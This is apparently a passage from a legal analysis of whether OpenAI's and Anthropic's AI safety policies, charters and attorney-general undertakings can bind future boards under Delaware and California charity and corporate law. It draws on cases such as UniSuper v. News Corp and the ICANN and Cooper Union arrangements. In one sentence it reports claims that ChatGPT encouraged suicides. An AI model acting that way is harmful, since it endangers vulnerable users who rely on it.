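OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how much the choice between a dated and a floating clause could matter. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI committed to stop further development once it assessed a model as having critical capability in certain fields, including cyber operations. It hadn't yet written safeguards for such models and planned to do so before any model reached that level. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI then designated its model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without updating the framework first. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the document. Ten days later, it restarted its largest training run.

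If the nonprofit's purpose clause had named the April 2025 framework by date, an attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether restarting the run breached the charitable purpose. The attorney general would have had to show that the run counted as further development of Astra and that the nonprofit was responsible for what its subsidiary did. Under a floating clause, which takes in the policy as amended, the directors could have protected themselves by finishing the update before restarting. The actual clause seems to name no policy, so the episode is at most evidence about whether the directors were careful and loyal.

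The example partly supports the dated clause, which would have made OpenAI deal with its own rule before continuing. But it also shows the problem with freezing a policy that OpenAI meant to finish later. The certificate would have contained a framework with no safeguards for the most dangerous models. Even if OpenAI's new measures were better than stopping, the directors would have needed an amendment to use them.

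OpenAI's promise to review the framework every year could also undermine a dated clause. A certificate that adopts every term of the 2025 version arguably adopts this promise too, so the directors could say that the certificate itself lets them revise the policy. A court might answer that naming a date would be pointless if the text could change. A clause that expressly excludes later versions would be safer.

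Drafters can also combine the two forms. A certificate could fix a few basic duties, such as testing for catastrophic risks before release, and let the board revise the tests and thresholds. It could instead allow only amendments that don't reduce protection, but a court would then often have to decide whether, for example, better monitoring makes up for a weaker filter. Judges would probably find the fixed duties much easier to apply.

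Any floating clause should also state who may amend the policy. If executives control it, they could change the content of the charity's purpose without a board vote, which is even harder to reconcile with section 242. Repeal is another gap, because a board that abolishes the policy could argue that there is nothing left to follow. A clause requiring compliance with a policy is probably better read as requiring the corporation to have one, but a one-page policy could satisfy that requirement.

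A floating clause also makes a breach harder to prove. Anyone can get a copy of the filed certificate, but the policy it refers to may have changed several times. The attorney general would have to establish which version was in force on the day of the release. The certificate could make this easier by requiring the corporation to keep and publish every version with its dates.

### OpenAI's partnership and LLC agreements

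OpenAI referred to the Charter in some of its binding documents, though not, as far as the quoted text shows, in the nonprofit's purpose clause. In March 2019 it created a limited partnership to raise money from investors, and its announcement excerpted the partnership agreement's terms on the priority of the mission. A limited liability company (LLC) later replaced the partnership as the for-profit arm, and its operating agreement had a similar priority rule.

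Not For Private Gain (2025), in its May letter to the attorneys general, quotes the operating agreement, under which the company exists to advance the nonprofit's mission, worded there as making sure that "safe artificial general intelligence" is built and benefits everyone. The company's duty to that mission and to "the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" outranks "any obligation to generate a profit". The phrase that the coalition quotes from the nonprofit's certificate does not include the word "safe".

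The passage comes close to meeting the general test. The Charter already existed, and the passage does much more than mention it, because it imposes a duty to the Charter's principles that takes precedence over profit. Identification is slightly less certain, because a corporate lawyer could take "OpenAI, Inc. Charter" to mean the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. But people don't usually describe a certificate as advancing principles, and the web page called the OpenAI Charter consists almost entirely of principles.

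The passage is less clear about how much of the Charter it takes in. The agreement refers to the Charter's "principles", which may not include every detail, such as the two-year trigger in the stop-and-assist promise. The passage also puts those principles ahead of profit but doesn't require the company to comply with them in every case. If OpenAI departed from the Charter for a reason other than profit, such as believing that its rival had become careless, the priority rule might not apply.

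The passage gives no date for the Charter and doesn't add "as amended from time to time", so a court would probably read it as referring to the Charter as it stood when the parties signed. OpenAI could reply that everyone knew the Charter was a statement of principles that could change over time, but it would then have to explain why investors had agreed to subordinate their returns to a document that OpenAI could rewrite.

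The duties in the passage belong to "the Company", meaning the for-profit LLC, and not to the nonprofit's directors, who owed their duties under the nonprofit's own certificate. Not For Private Gain explains that the LLC had used the contract to match its duties to those of the nonprofit. The contract didn't add anything to the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

The priority rule still gave the nonprofit's directors something to protect. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit company, so the directors had the power to insist on the rule. If they had let the company abandon the Charter to increase its profits, an attorney general could have argued that they had failed to use that power for the mission. The investors were also parties to the agreement, but they had little reason to sue to enforce a clause that put their returns second.

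The priority rule survived several changes to OpenAI's board, but it did not survive the LLC's conversion in October 2025 into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with its own certificate of incorporation. To keep any term of the LLC agreement as part of the company's constitution, OpenAI had to put it in the new certificate.

### The certificate of OpenAI Group PBC

OpenAI filed the new certificate on 28 October 2025. Article III, headed "Public Benefit", states the company's mission, which is the same as the nonprofit's. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites the second paragraph of that article for the mission and for the rule that, on safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission.

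The rule departs sharply from the ordinary law of public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. But it is narrower than the rule in the LLC agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit in everything the company did. The coalition regrets that the new rule doesn't expressly cover other decisions where mission and profit might conflict, such as lobbying.

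The certificate does not include the stop-and-assist promise. Not For Private Gain writes that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally, and that this "is not currently the case". In its table of outcomes, the coalition still counts the promise as preserved, because the attorneys general had required the company to adopt the Charter as its principles. The two statements are consistent if adopting principles is different from incorporating them, as the general test would suggest.

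The coalition's statement doesn't settle whether the certificate mentions the Charter in some other way. The parts of the certificate that the California Attorney General (2025) quotes and describes in the memorandum with OpenAI don't mention it. Under a separate paragraph of the memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter. Delaware's attorney general used stronger wording in Delaware News (2025), describing the PBC's mission as including the use of the Charter's principles. But a description in a press release can't add a term to a certificate, and even a passing reference in the certificate itself wouldn't meet the test without words of adoption.

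The safety rule depends on something outside the certificate. The memorandum describes the rule as covering safety and security issues, "including in connection with all actions and decisions" of the SSC's members in that role. The SSC's actions can therefore help determine when PBC directors must ignore profit. This looks like a proper use of section 102(d), since a committee's decision is an action by a "body".

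It also means that the rule's reach may depend partly on the nonprofit board's resolution giving the SSC its powers. If the board narrowed those powers, fewer decisions would go through the committee. The rule should still cover the same issues, because "including" suggests that the committee's decisions are only examples. But *Not for Private Gain* points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it treats as a safety or security issue. Without an SSC decision to cite, an attorney general could struggle to prove that the rule covered a particular business decision.

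As the memorandum describes it, the rule does not refer to any safety policy. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework without amending the PBC's certificate, as long as the directors consider only the mission when they do so. In this respect the certificate is like the bare clause.

The PBC's certificate is harder to change than an ordinary one, though. As long as the nonprofit holds its special Class N shares, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend any provision of Article III. That article contains the mission and, if Not For Private Gain's citation is correct, the safety rule. According to the coalition, OpenAI had not amended the certificate by September 2026.

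The nonprofit's veto also gives charity law some indirect influence over the certificate. If the PBC asked to delete the safety rule, the nonprofit's directors would have to decide whether agreeing would serve the charitable purpose, and an attorney general could challenge their decision. This matters because enforcement within the PBC is weak. Only significant stockholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, and Not For Private Gain found no reported case of one doing so.

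Even if the PBC's certificate had copied out the whole Charter, the Charter would not have become a term of the nonprofit's charitable purpose. It would have bound the directors of a for-profit company. To make it a term of the nonprofit's purpose, the nonprofit's directors would have to put it in the nonprofit's own certificate, with wording closer to the dated clause than to the sentence they filed in 2020. Adding it to the bylaws would be easier, but a later vote could also remove it more easily.

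## Whether a board can bind later boards to a safety policy

A board can normally repeal a safety policy with the same power an earlier board used to adopt it. To make the policy bind later boards, a board has to give someone else a say in its repeal. Voting for the policy again, which boards often call ratifying it, doesn't give anyone else a say.

### Three meanings of ratification

A board can ratify a policy that management has written. This can matter inside the organisation, because the directors can require executives to come back to them before changing anything. But the policy is still only a board resolution, and the next board can repeal it by the same majority.

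Ratification can also mean reaffirming an old policy. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to reaffirm the 2018 Charter. The vote would end the uncertainty about whether the directors ever adopted it, and an attorney general could use the vote as evidence of what the directors believed when they voted. But a later board could still repeal the Charter with a single vote, no matter how many earlier boards had reaffirmed it.

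Lawyers also use the word for fixing a defective corporate act, which is a step the corporation had the power to take but made a procedural mistake in taking. For example, directors who act without a meeting must all consent in writing, and one might have forgotten to sign. Under section 204 of Delaware's corporation law, the board can adopt a resolution that identifies the act and the mistake, and the act then counts as valid from its original date. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery can validate the act instead.

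The cure gives an act the legal status it would have had without the mistake. A cured board resolution on safety is still a board resolution, so a later board can repeal it. Curing a defective amendment to the certificate of incorporation would matter more, because it could put the policy in the certificate. But the procedure only repairs acts that a board tried to take. OpenAI couldn't use it to add the Charter's other promises to the 2020 amendment unless its directors had tried to include them and failed, and there is no sign of that.

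### What can take away the power to repeal

A bylaw can protect a policy if amending the bylaw requires the consent of someone outside the board. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did not provide this protection, because only the members could amend them and the members were the directors. California law expressly allows a nonprofit's bylaws to require a named person who is neither a director nor a member to approve amendments in writing. In Delaware, where the members of a nonstock corporation normally control its bylaws, a charity could admit an outside organisation as a member and require its vote for any amendment.

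A contract can also protect a policy, because the corporation remains bound by its contracts when its board changes. Suppose a foundation gives an AI nonprofit $50 million, and the nonprofit promises in return to have outsiders test every model before release for five years. A new board could vote to end the testing in the second year, but the foundation could sue. It might get an order to continue the tests, or it might get only its money back, in which case a nonprofit that could afford to repay it could end the tests. The foundation could also decide not to sue, or release the nonprofit from the promise, so a contract protects a safety policy only while the other party is willing to enforce it.

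Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed. This is the hardest of these routes to plan, because it depends on what the other person did in response.

### UniSuper v. News Corporation

The leading Delaware case on whether a board can promise to keep a policy is about a media company's takeover defences. In April 2004 News Corporation, which Rupert Murdoch ran, proposed to move its legal home from Australia to Delaware. The public shareholders voted separately from the Murdoch family, so they could block the move.

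Some of them worried about "poison pills", which companies use to fend off hostile buyers, usually by letting every other shareholder buy new shares cheaply. A board needs shareholders' approval to adopt one under Australian law, but not under Delaware law. The Australian Council of Super Investors, a nonprofit that advises pension funds, asked News Corporation to ban poison pills in its new certificate of incorporation. The company refused in late September. The council then publicised the dispute, opposition grew among large investors, and on 1 October the company reopened talks.

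They settled five issues within days. Three went into the certificate, including a promise to keep the company's full listing on the Australian stock exchange. For the fourth, Murdoch signed agreements on the sale of his shares that he couldn't change without the other shareholders' approval. On the fifth, the poison pill, the company offered only a board policy. Its general counsel said there wasn't enough time to draft an amendment that covered everything people might call a poison pill.

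News Corporation announced the policy in a press release and a letter to shareholders. Under it, any pill adopted without shareholders' approval would expire after a year unless they ratified it, and the board wouldn't "roll over" an expiring pill into a similar new one. The shareholders approved the move on 26 October. Thirteen days later, Liberty Media revealed that it had arranged to raise its stake to more than 17% of the voting shares. The board adopted a pill the same day and announced that it might or might not follow its policy in future. In November 2005 it extended the pill without a vote.

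In *Unisuper Ltd. v. News Corporation* (Chandler, 2005), a group of mostly Australian pension funds sued News Corporation, whose main defence was that a board can revoke its policies whenever it likes. The head of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that this is the usual rule, because a board with the power to adopt a policy must also have the power to rescind it. But he thought it equally well established that a contract to adopt a policy and keep it in place may be enforceable if others justifiably relied on it.

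The case therefore depended on what News Corporation had promised. If it had promised only to adopt a policy, it could keep that promise and still repeal the policy the next day. Chandler indicated that he would probably have dismissed the claim for a written contract if the company had announced nothing more. But the company had also told shareholders that the policy wouldn't permit rollovers, which could mean that the board had agreed not to rescind it before shareholders voted, so he let the contract claim go ahead. He also let the funds argue promissory estoppel, based on an alleged oral promise by the general counsel to the council's president.

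He dismissed the claim that the directors had breached their fiduciary duties because the funds hadn't alleged that the directors were self-interested, uninformed or acting in bad faith. This fits the view that a policy is only evidence of directors' duties, since departing from the policy wasn't a breach in itself, even though the board had announced it to every shareholder.

The ruling is easy to overstate because Chandler had to assume that the funds' allegations were true, and he found few facts behind them. He wondered why such sophisticated investors had accepted a policy, "a more transitory right than a charter provision", when they had won charter provisions on other issues. Nobody seemed to know how long the policy was meant to last, or whether a future board could adopt a new pill after shareholders had voted one down. A month later, in *UniSuper, et al. v. News Corporation, et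 al* (Chandler, 2006), he said he viewed the alleged contract with "great skepticism" and allowed the company to seek an early appeal.

In the same opinion he explained that News Corporation could have avoided the problem by telling shareholders that the board reserved the right to rescind the policy, or by negotiating a "fiduciary out", a clause that releases directors from a promise when their duties require it. He suspected that the company would not have won the votes it needed if it had reserved a right to rescind, because shareholders would have seen how little the promise was worth.

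The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear the early appeal. According to IPE (2006), the board backed down shortly before the trial date of 24 April and agreed to let shareholders vote at that year's annual meeting on extending the pill. The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the contract existed.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Chancery Court Denies News Corp's Motion to Dismiss* (2005) warned that the decision had potentially important implications for the boards of all Delaware corporations. According to *shareholder v director powers* (2006), the scholars Gordon Smith and Steve Bainbridge thought the decision was wrong and objected to letting shareholders use an agreement to restrict the board's statutory power to manage the company. The basic idea has survived, though. In a 2015 opinion published by Delaware Courts, the Court of Chancery listed a valid and enforceable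 agreement among the things that can limit a board's power to adopt a poison pill.

Applied to AI, the case depends on whether a developer promised to keep a safety policy in place or only to have one. A developer that tells donors "we have adopted a policy of testing every model" has probably promised very little. It promises much more if it says "we will not release a model untested, and we will not change this rule without your consent," particularly if the donors gave money in return.

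### Duties that directors can't contract away

News Corporation also argued that Delaware courts won't enforce a contract that requires directors to do nothing when their fiduciary duties require them to act, and it relied on three decisions of the state's supreme court. This argument could be a bigger obstacle for safety policies.

In *Paramount*, a board agreed to sell the company to one bidder and accepted terms that, it claimed, prevented it from negotiating with a rival that offered more. In *Quickturn*, a board facing a hostile bid changed its poison pill so that newly elected directors couldn't remove it for their first six months. In *Omnicare*, a board agreed to put a merger to a vote even if it later turned against the deal, and two directors who together held most of the votes promised to vote for the merger. The supreme court refused to enforce the restrictions in all three cases.

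*Quickturn* is the case closest to a safety policy. If a board resolved that nobody could repeal its policy for five years, it would be trying to control future directors, much as the Quickturn board did. A later board that thought the policy was harming the mission would have a strong argument that it could ignore the five-year rule.

Some long-term promises are still valid. As Chandler pointed out, any contract limits what a board can do, and the statute doesn't forbid boards to make contracts. A five-year agreement to pay an outside laboratory for testing is a fairly ordinary business contract. An agreement never to release a model without a particular rival's permission would be much more doubtful, because the directors would have given up a central decision in all circumstances.

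The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it falls somewhere in between. Keeping it would require OpenAI to give up a large part of its work, which sounds like a core decision. But a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose, and helping someone else build AGI safely could serve OpenAI's purpose well. If OpenAI signed an agreement with a named rival to carry out the promise, that rival could sue to enforce it. Until then, no particular developer has an obvious contract to enforce.

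Chandler distinguished the three supreme court cases because those boards had taken power away from shareholders, while News Corporation had given shareholders a vote. He compared the board to the shareholders' agent, who he thought can't refuse their instructions by claiming to know better. This reasoning is hard to apply to a charity, because it has no shareholders and its beneficiaries can't vote. A foundation or testing laboratory that contracts with the charity is an outsider.

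The attorney general is perhaps the nearest equivalent to the shareholders because she represents the beneficiaries, although she doesn't own the charity and has no general power to run it. A court that followed Chandler's reasoning might be more willing to enforce a safety promise made to her than the same promise made to a business partner. Otherwise, the charity's counterparty would have to rely on the ordinary rule that corporations can make binding contracts, and deal with *Benwood*, where the Court of Chancery refused to hold a foundation's trustees to their agreement about future appointments.

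The limit can apply to bylaws too. A pension fund proposed a bylaw at the software company CA that would have made the board reimburse certain shareholders for the cost of campaigning for their own candidates. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the bylaw would be unlawful because it left the directors no way to refuse payment when their duties forbade it.

A safety bylaw might need a similar escape clause. Suppose the bylaw bans the release of any model that fails a test, and one such model could help stop a pandemic. A court might insist that directors be able to release it. But if the bylaw lets directors depart from a safeguard whenever they think their duties require it, a later board that wants to drop the safeguard will probably use that clause. A provision in the certificate is less likely to need such a clause, because the Delaware statute gives the board its managerial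 power "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the certificate.

### ICANN's 2016 bylaws

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, found a way to protect its commitments from its own board. In 2009 it signed an Affirmation of Commitments with the US Department of Commerce. Its promises included making decisions in the public interest and undergoing regular reviews of its accountability and of the security of the domain name system. Either side could end the agreement with 120 days' notice.

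That was tolerable while the US government could pressure ICANN through a separate contract for some of its main technical functions. When the government decided to let that contract expire, people who depended on ICANN worried that nothing would stop a future board from abandoning the commitments. ICANN therefore moved the main ones into new bylaws, which took effect on 1 October 2016.

The bylaws protect the most important provisions, including ICANN's mission and commitments, as "Fundamental Bylaws". Changing one requires the votes of three quarters of the directors and the approval of a separate body called the Empowered Community. This body consists of five groups, including ones that represent governments, internet users and the managers of country-code domains such as .uk. The board can amend other bylaws with a two-thirds vote, but the Empowered Community can reject those amendments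 and can also remove directors.

ICANN also provides an independent review process. If an action allegedly violated the articles or bylaws, the Empowered Community or a person or organisation harmed by the action can take the dispute to a panel of outside arbitrators. The panel decides whether ICANN broke its own rules. Under the bylaws, its decision is binding to the extent the law allows.

A safety-focused nonprofit could copy most of this by putting a few basic commitments in its bylaws, requiring a named outside body to approve any change, and letting that body take breaches to arbitration. Such a commitment would do far better on the four questions than a policy on a website. It would still rank below the articles and might not be a term of the charitable purpose, but directors would have to obey it either way.

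The hard part would be finding an outside body that is independent, competent and likely to last. ICANN could draw on groups that already took part in its work and had strong reasons to keep watching it. AI safety has no comparable set of groups with an agreed membership. ICANN's board also had an unusually strong reason to accept the new limits, because the government made better accountability a condition of giving up its role. Directors have less reason to agree to an irrevocable policy if they can attract money and staff with one they can revoke.

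### Who can amend Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with its board's approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board then approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. When announcing the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and noted that the trustees hold no equity in the company.

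Consultation doesn't give the trust a veto. The trust has more power through its right to elect directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust elected directors to four of Anthropic's seven board seats as of October 2026, but one of those seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. So if the chief executive had proposed a change to the policy, and the trust's three sitting directors had opposed it while the other three supported it, he could have passed it himself.

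The policy gives the trust a veto over some decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve it. But this veto exists only because the policy provides for it, and the board could remove it after consulting the trust, even if the trust objected.

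OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives management more control. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The board can reverse that decision, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the process.

| Question | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version |
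|---|---|---|
| Who reviews or proposes changes? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation |
| Who approves changes? | The board | The chief executive or a designated person |
| What can other bodies do? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust must be consulted | The board can reverse the decision, and the SSC has oversight |
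| What has the company promised about updates? | To publish each new version by its effective date, with a list of changes | To review the framework at least once a year |

The SSC might now have more power than the framework suggests, because the restructuring gave it a contractual right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions. If weakening the framework counts as such an action, the committee could presumably block it, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract's terms. The committee has used its powers over individual models, formally requesting a delay twice, according to May 2026 testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter. The committee's authority rests partly on a board resolution that the nonprofit's directors can change.

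### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes added protections. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Other changes relaxed the rules. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance, and promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees.

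Anthropic has also changed a deadline after missing it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The change may well have been sensible, but if the rule had been in the certificate of incorporation, Anthropic would have had to file an amendment to change it.

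The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the new version, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it couldn't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

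Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen. So the board removed the commitment before it had required a pause, and nobody learned whether Anthropic would have obeyed it if doing so had seriously hurt the company.

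Anthropic retained some conditional commitments. If it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is almost the reverse of the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing when a careful rival got close. Anthropic also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

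Anthropic's rules required the board to approve the February rewrite after consulting the trust, but didn't require the consent of the trust, the employees, the shareholders or any public authority. The board could therefore remove a commitment that many people had regarded as the centre of the policy by the same procedure it would use to change a minor definition.

Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can revoke a safety policy, but it isn't evidence about charity law because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But its directors may balance that benefit against shareholders' interests, and its assets aren't dedicated to charity.

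A Delaware nonprofit with the same amendment rule could have made the same change by the same vote, but in its case an attorney general could then have asked whether the change threatened the charitable purpose. Anthropic's argument about competitors would have been a respectable answer, since it is about what is best for the world. To succeed, an attorney general would probably have needed evidence that the directors didn't believe that argument.

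An employee might have had the best chance of bringing a claim like the one in *UniSuper*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because of the commitment to pause could argue that Anthropic made a promise, expected people like her to rely on it, and left her worse off by dropping it.

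She would probably lose. Anthropic had published a procedure for changing the policy from the beginning, which comes close to the express reservation that Chandler thought News Corporation should have made. She would therefore struggle to show that she reasonably expected the commitment to be permanent. Even if she won, a court would be more likely to award her lost pay than to order the company to restore the commitment.

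In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. On 30 November it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress by January wasn't good enough. He describes the company's recent safety measures as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. For now, Anthropic is also free to shorten the delay.

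## Undertakings to attorneys general and the OpenAI agreements of October 2025

A charity can also give the attorney general a say in whether it keeps a safety commitment by making an undertaking. This is a promise to a public authority, usually made to keep the authority from objecting to a transaction. OpenAI gave undertakings to California and Delaware in October 2025, when it needed both states to allow its restructuring. The undertakings made some of its safety arrangements much harder to abandon, but most of them only specify who makes safety decisions, and very few require a particular decision.

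### From a letter to a court order

In the weakest form of undertaking, the attorney general writes a letter of no objection, which lists the assurances the office relied on. If the charity breaks an assurance, the attorney general can withdraw the letter and bring the lawsuit she had held back. She still has to prove that the charity violated charity law, and the transaction may have closed years earlier. She can use the broken assurance as evidence, much as she could use a broken policy.

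With a signed agreement, an attorney general can sue for breach and has to prove only what the charity promised and that it didn't do it. A court could award damages, but the harm from a skipped safety review is hard to value, so she would normally ask the court to order the charity to keep its promise. New York has a variant called an assurance of discontinuance, in which an organisation agrees to stop a practice. Breaking the assurance counts as proof that the organisation violated the underlying law, unless it can rebut that proof.

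A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated. Anyone who disobeys it is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines or add further requirements.

| Form | What the attorney general must prove after a breach | Usual remedy | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of no objection | A violation of charity law | Withdrawal of the letter and an ordinary lawsuit | The attorney general |
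| Signed agreement | A broken promise | An order to perform, or damages | Both parties together |
| Consent decree | Disobedience of the order | Contempt penalties or further orders | The court |

### Free tuition at Cooper Union

The Cooper Union, a college of art, architecture and engineering in New York, gave its undergraduates free tuition for more than a century. In 2013 its trustees, who faced large deficits, voted to charge tuition to students entering from 2014. Professors, students and alumni sued, arguing that the founder, Peter Cooper, had required free education in the 1859 deed that set up the school. The trustees treated free tuition for degree students as a policy they could change. The deed partly supported each side, because it called for free courses but described them as night classes.

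New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated and in September 2015 announced a consent decree, which a judge later approved. The trustees could keep charging tuition for the time being, but they had to try in good faith to make the college free again. They also had to create a Free Education Committee to plan how, accept an independent financial monitor, and add students and alumni to the board. In 2018 they adopted a ten-year plan to restore free tuition for all undergraduates.

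No court ever decided whether free tuition was a term of Cooper's trust. The decree made that question much less important, because the trustees now owed the court a good-faith effort whatever the deed meant. The critics had argued that the college must be free, but the decree only required the trustees to work towards making it free while students kept paying.

An attorney general could do the same with a disputed safety policy. A decree could have required OpenAI to plan how to carry out the Charter's stop-and-assist promise, without anyone deciding whether the promise belonged to the charitable purpose. Neither state's arrangement with OpenAI took that form.

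### California's memorandum and the charitable purpose

The California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI is a signed agreement with twenty-one paragraphs on the new structure, one in which the attorney general agrees not to object, and six of legal terms. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24). The parties can end the memorandum only by mutual written consent (paragraph 27), and it has no expiry date. A new OpenAI board could repeal a policy on its own, but it could not withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. But a future board and a future attorney general could agree to end the memorandum without asking a judge, which the Cooper Union trustees could not have done with their decree.

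The memorandum calls OpenAI's commitments "Representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact, but introduces them with "It is therefore agreed". If a commitment is only a representation and proves false, the attorney general has a reason to reopen his decision not to object. That remedy would be awkward now, because investors have put money into the restructured company and a court would be very reluctant to unwind it. If the commitment is a promise, he can ask a court to order OpenAI to keep it. A court would probably treat the terms about future conduct as promises, because the memorandum chooses a court for disputes and requires both sides' consent to end it, and those terms would make little sense if OpenAI had promised nothing.

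Paragraph 3 makes the PBC's mission identical to the nonprofit's and provides that the nonprofit's mission, as codified in its certificate, "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". The words "as of the Recapitalization" fix the mission on the day of the restructuring and might not forbid a later amendment. But if the nonprofit did amend its purpose, the PBC would have to change its own mission too to keep the two identical, and a change to the PBC's mission requires notice to the attorney general.

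Two other paragraphs bear on whether policies can be terms of the purpose. Paragraph 6 requires the board to make the nonprofit carry out its charitable purpose "in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation". This wording strongly supports the strict view, since it ties the purpose to the filed document and mentions no policy. Paragraph 5 lists a duty to act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" separately from the duties of loyalty and care. This looks a lot like the duty of obedience, and it means California doesn't have to persuade a court that such a duty exists.

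The two attorneys general had taken a broader position a month earlier. After reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board that ensuring safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. They derived a duty of safety from the purpose itself, without relying on the Charter or any framework. If they are right, the purpose already requires some level of safety, and the policies serve mainly as a guide to what that level is.

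The memorandum adds little detail at that level. The closest term is paragraph 12, under which OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The paragraph names no specific measures, so OpenAI could drop any one safeguard and still comply as long as it kept some others.

### Whether the PBC must follow the Charter

Paragraph 4 is a single sentence under which the PBC "will publish" the OpenAI Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

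OpenAI could argue that this creates only a duty to publish, which it meets by keeping a web page online. The sentence has one main verb, and everything after "which" describes the document. Where the parties wanted a duty to act, they wrote it plainly, as in paragraph 6, where the board "shall cause" the nonprofit to carry out its purpose. Paragraph 25 makes the written terms complete, so the attorney general couldn't rely on a separate understanding that the PBC would obey the Charter.

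The attorney general could reply that the Charter had already been online for seven years, so a promise merely to publish it would have gained him almost nothing. The description also says that the PBC "will" use these principles, and the memorandum ordinarily uses "will" to state an obligation, for example where the nonprofit "will provide" notice of changes. The whole paragraph is also one of the representations on which the attorney general relied, so a PBC that never meant to use the principles would have misled him even if the only enforceable promise was to publish them.

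Not For Private Gain quotes an attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The remark is some evidence that the negotiators saw the concession as more than a promise to keep the Charter on a web page. A California court might not give it much weight, though, because it was made to a newspaper by an attorney for Delaware.

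Not For Private Gain reads the paragraph as a duty to adopt the Charter, and argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had therefore recommitted itself to the stop-and-assist promise. In its September 2026 review, the coalition repeated that the PBC must adopt the Charter, but in the table of results it summarised the same paragraph as a duty to publish the Charter and marked OpenAI compliant because it was still on the website. If adopting the Charter means following it, the coalition would have needed evidence of how OpenAI behaves to mark it compliant.

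The reading that requires the PBC to use the principles is probably better, because the other makes half the sentence redundant. But "use" is vague. Suppose a rival came within two years of building AGI. The PBC's directors would have used the Charter's principles if they considered the stop-and-assist promise and honestly concluded that the rival wasn't safety-conscious, but not if they refused to discuss the promise because OpenAI's shares would fall. The duty would then require the board to take the Charter seriously, and an attorney general could enforce it only if the board had plainly failed to do so.

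OpenAI's new principles of April 2026, which reportedly omit the stop-and-assist promise, are the closest thing so far to a test. On the narrow reading, they don't matter as long as the Charter remains online. On the wider reading, the attorney general could ask the PBC which set of principles it uses. If the PBC answered that it used only the new set, that would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 4.

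The paragraph identifies the Charter "as published at" a web address but gives no date. As with the undated reference in the old LLC agreement, a court would probably take the reference to mean the text that existed when the parties signed.

Even the wider reading makes the Charter only the subject of a contractual duty about how the PBC pursues the Mission, not a term of the nonprofit's charitable purpose. If the two sides ever ended the memorandum, that duty would end too, but the nonprofit's charitable purpose would remain.

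### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

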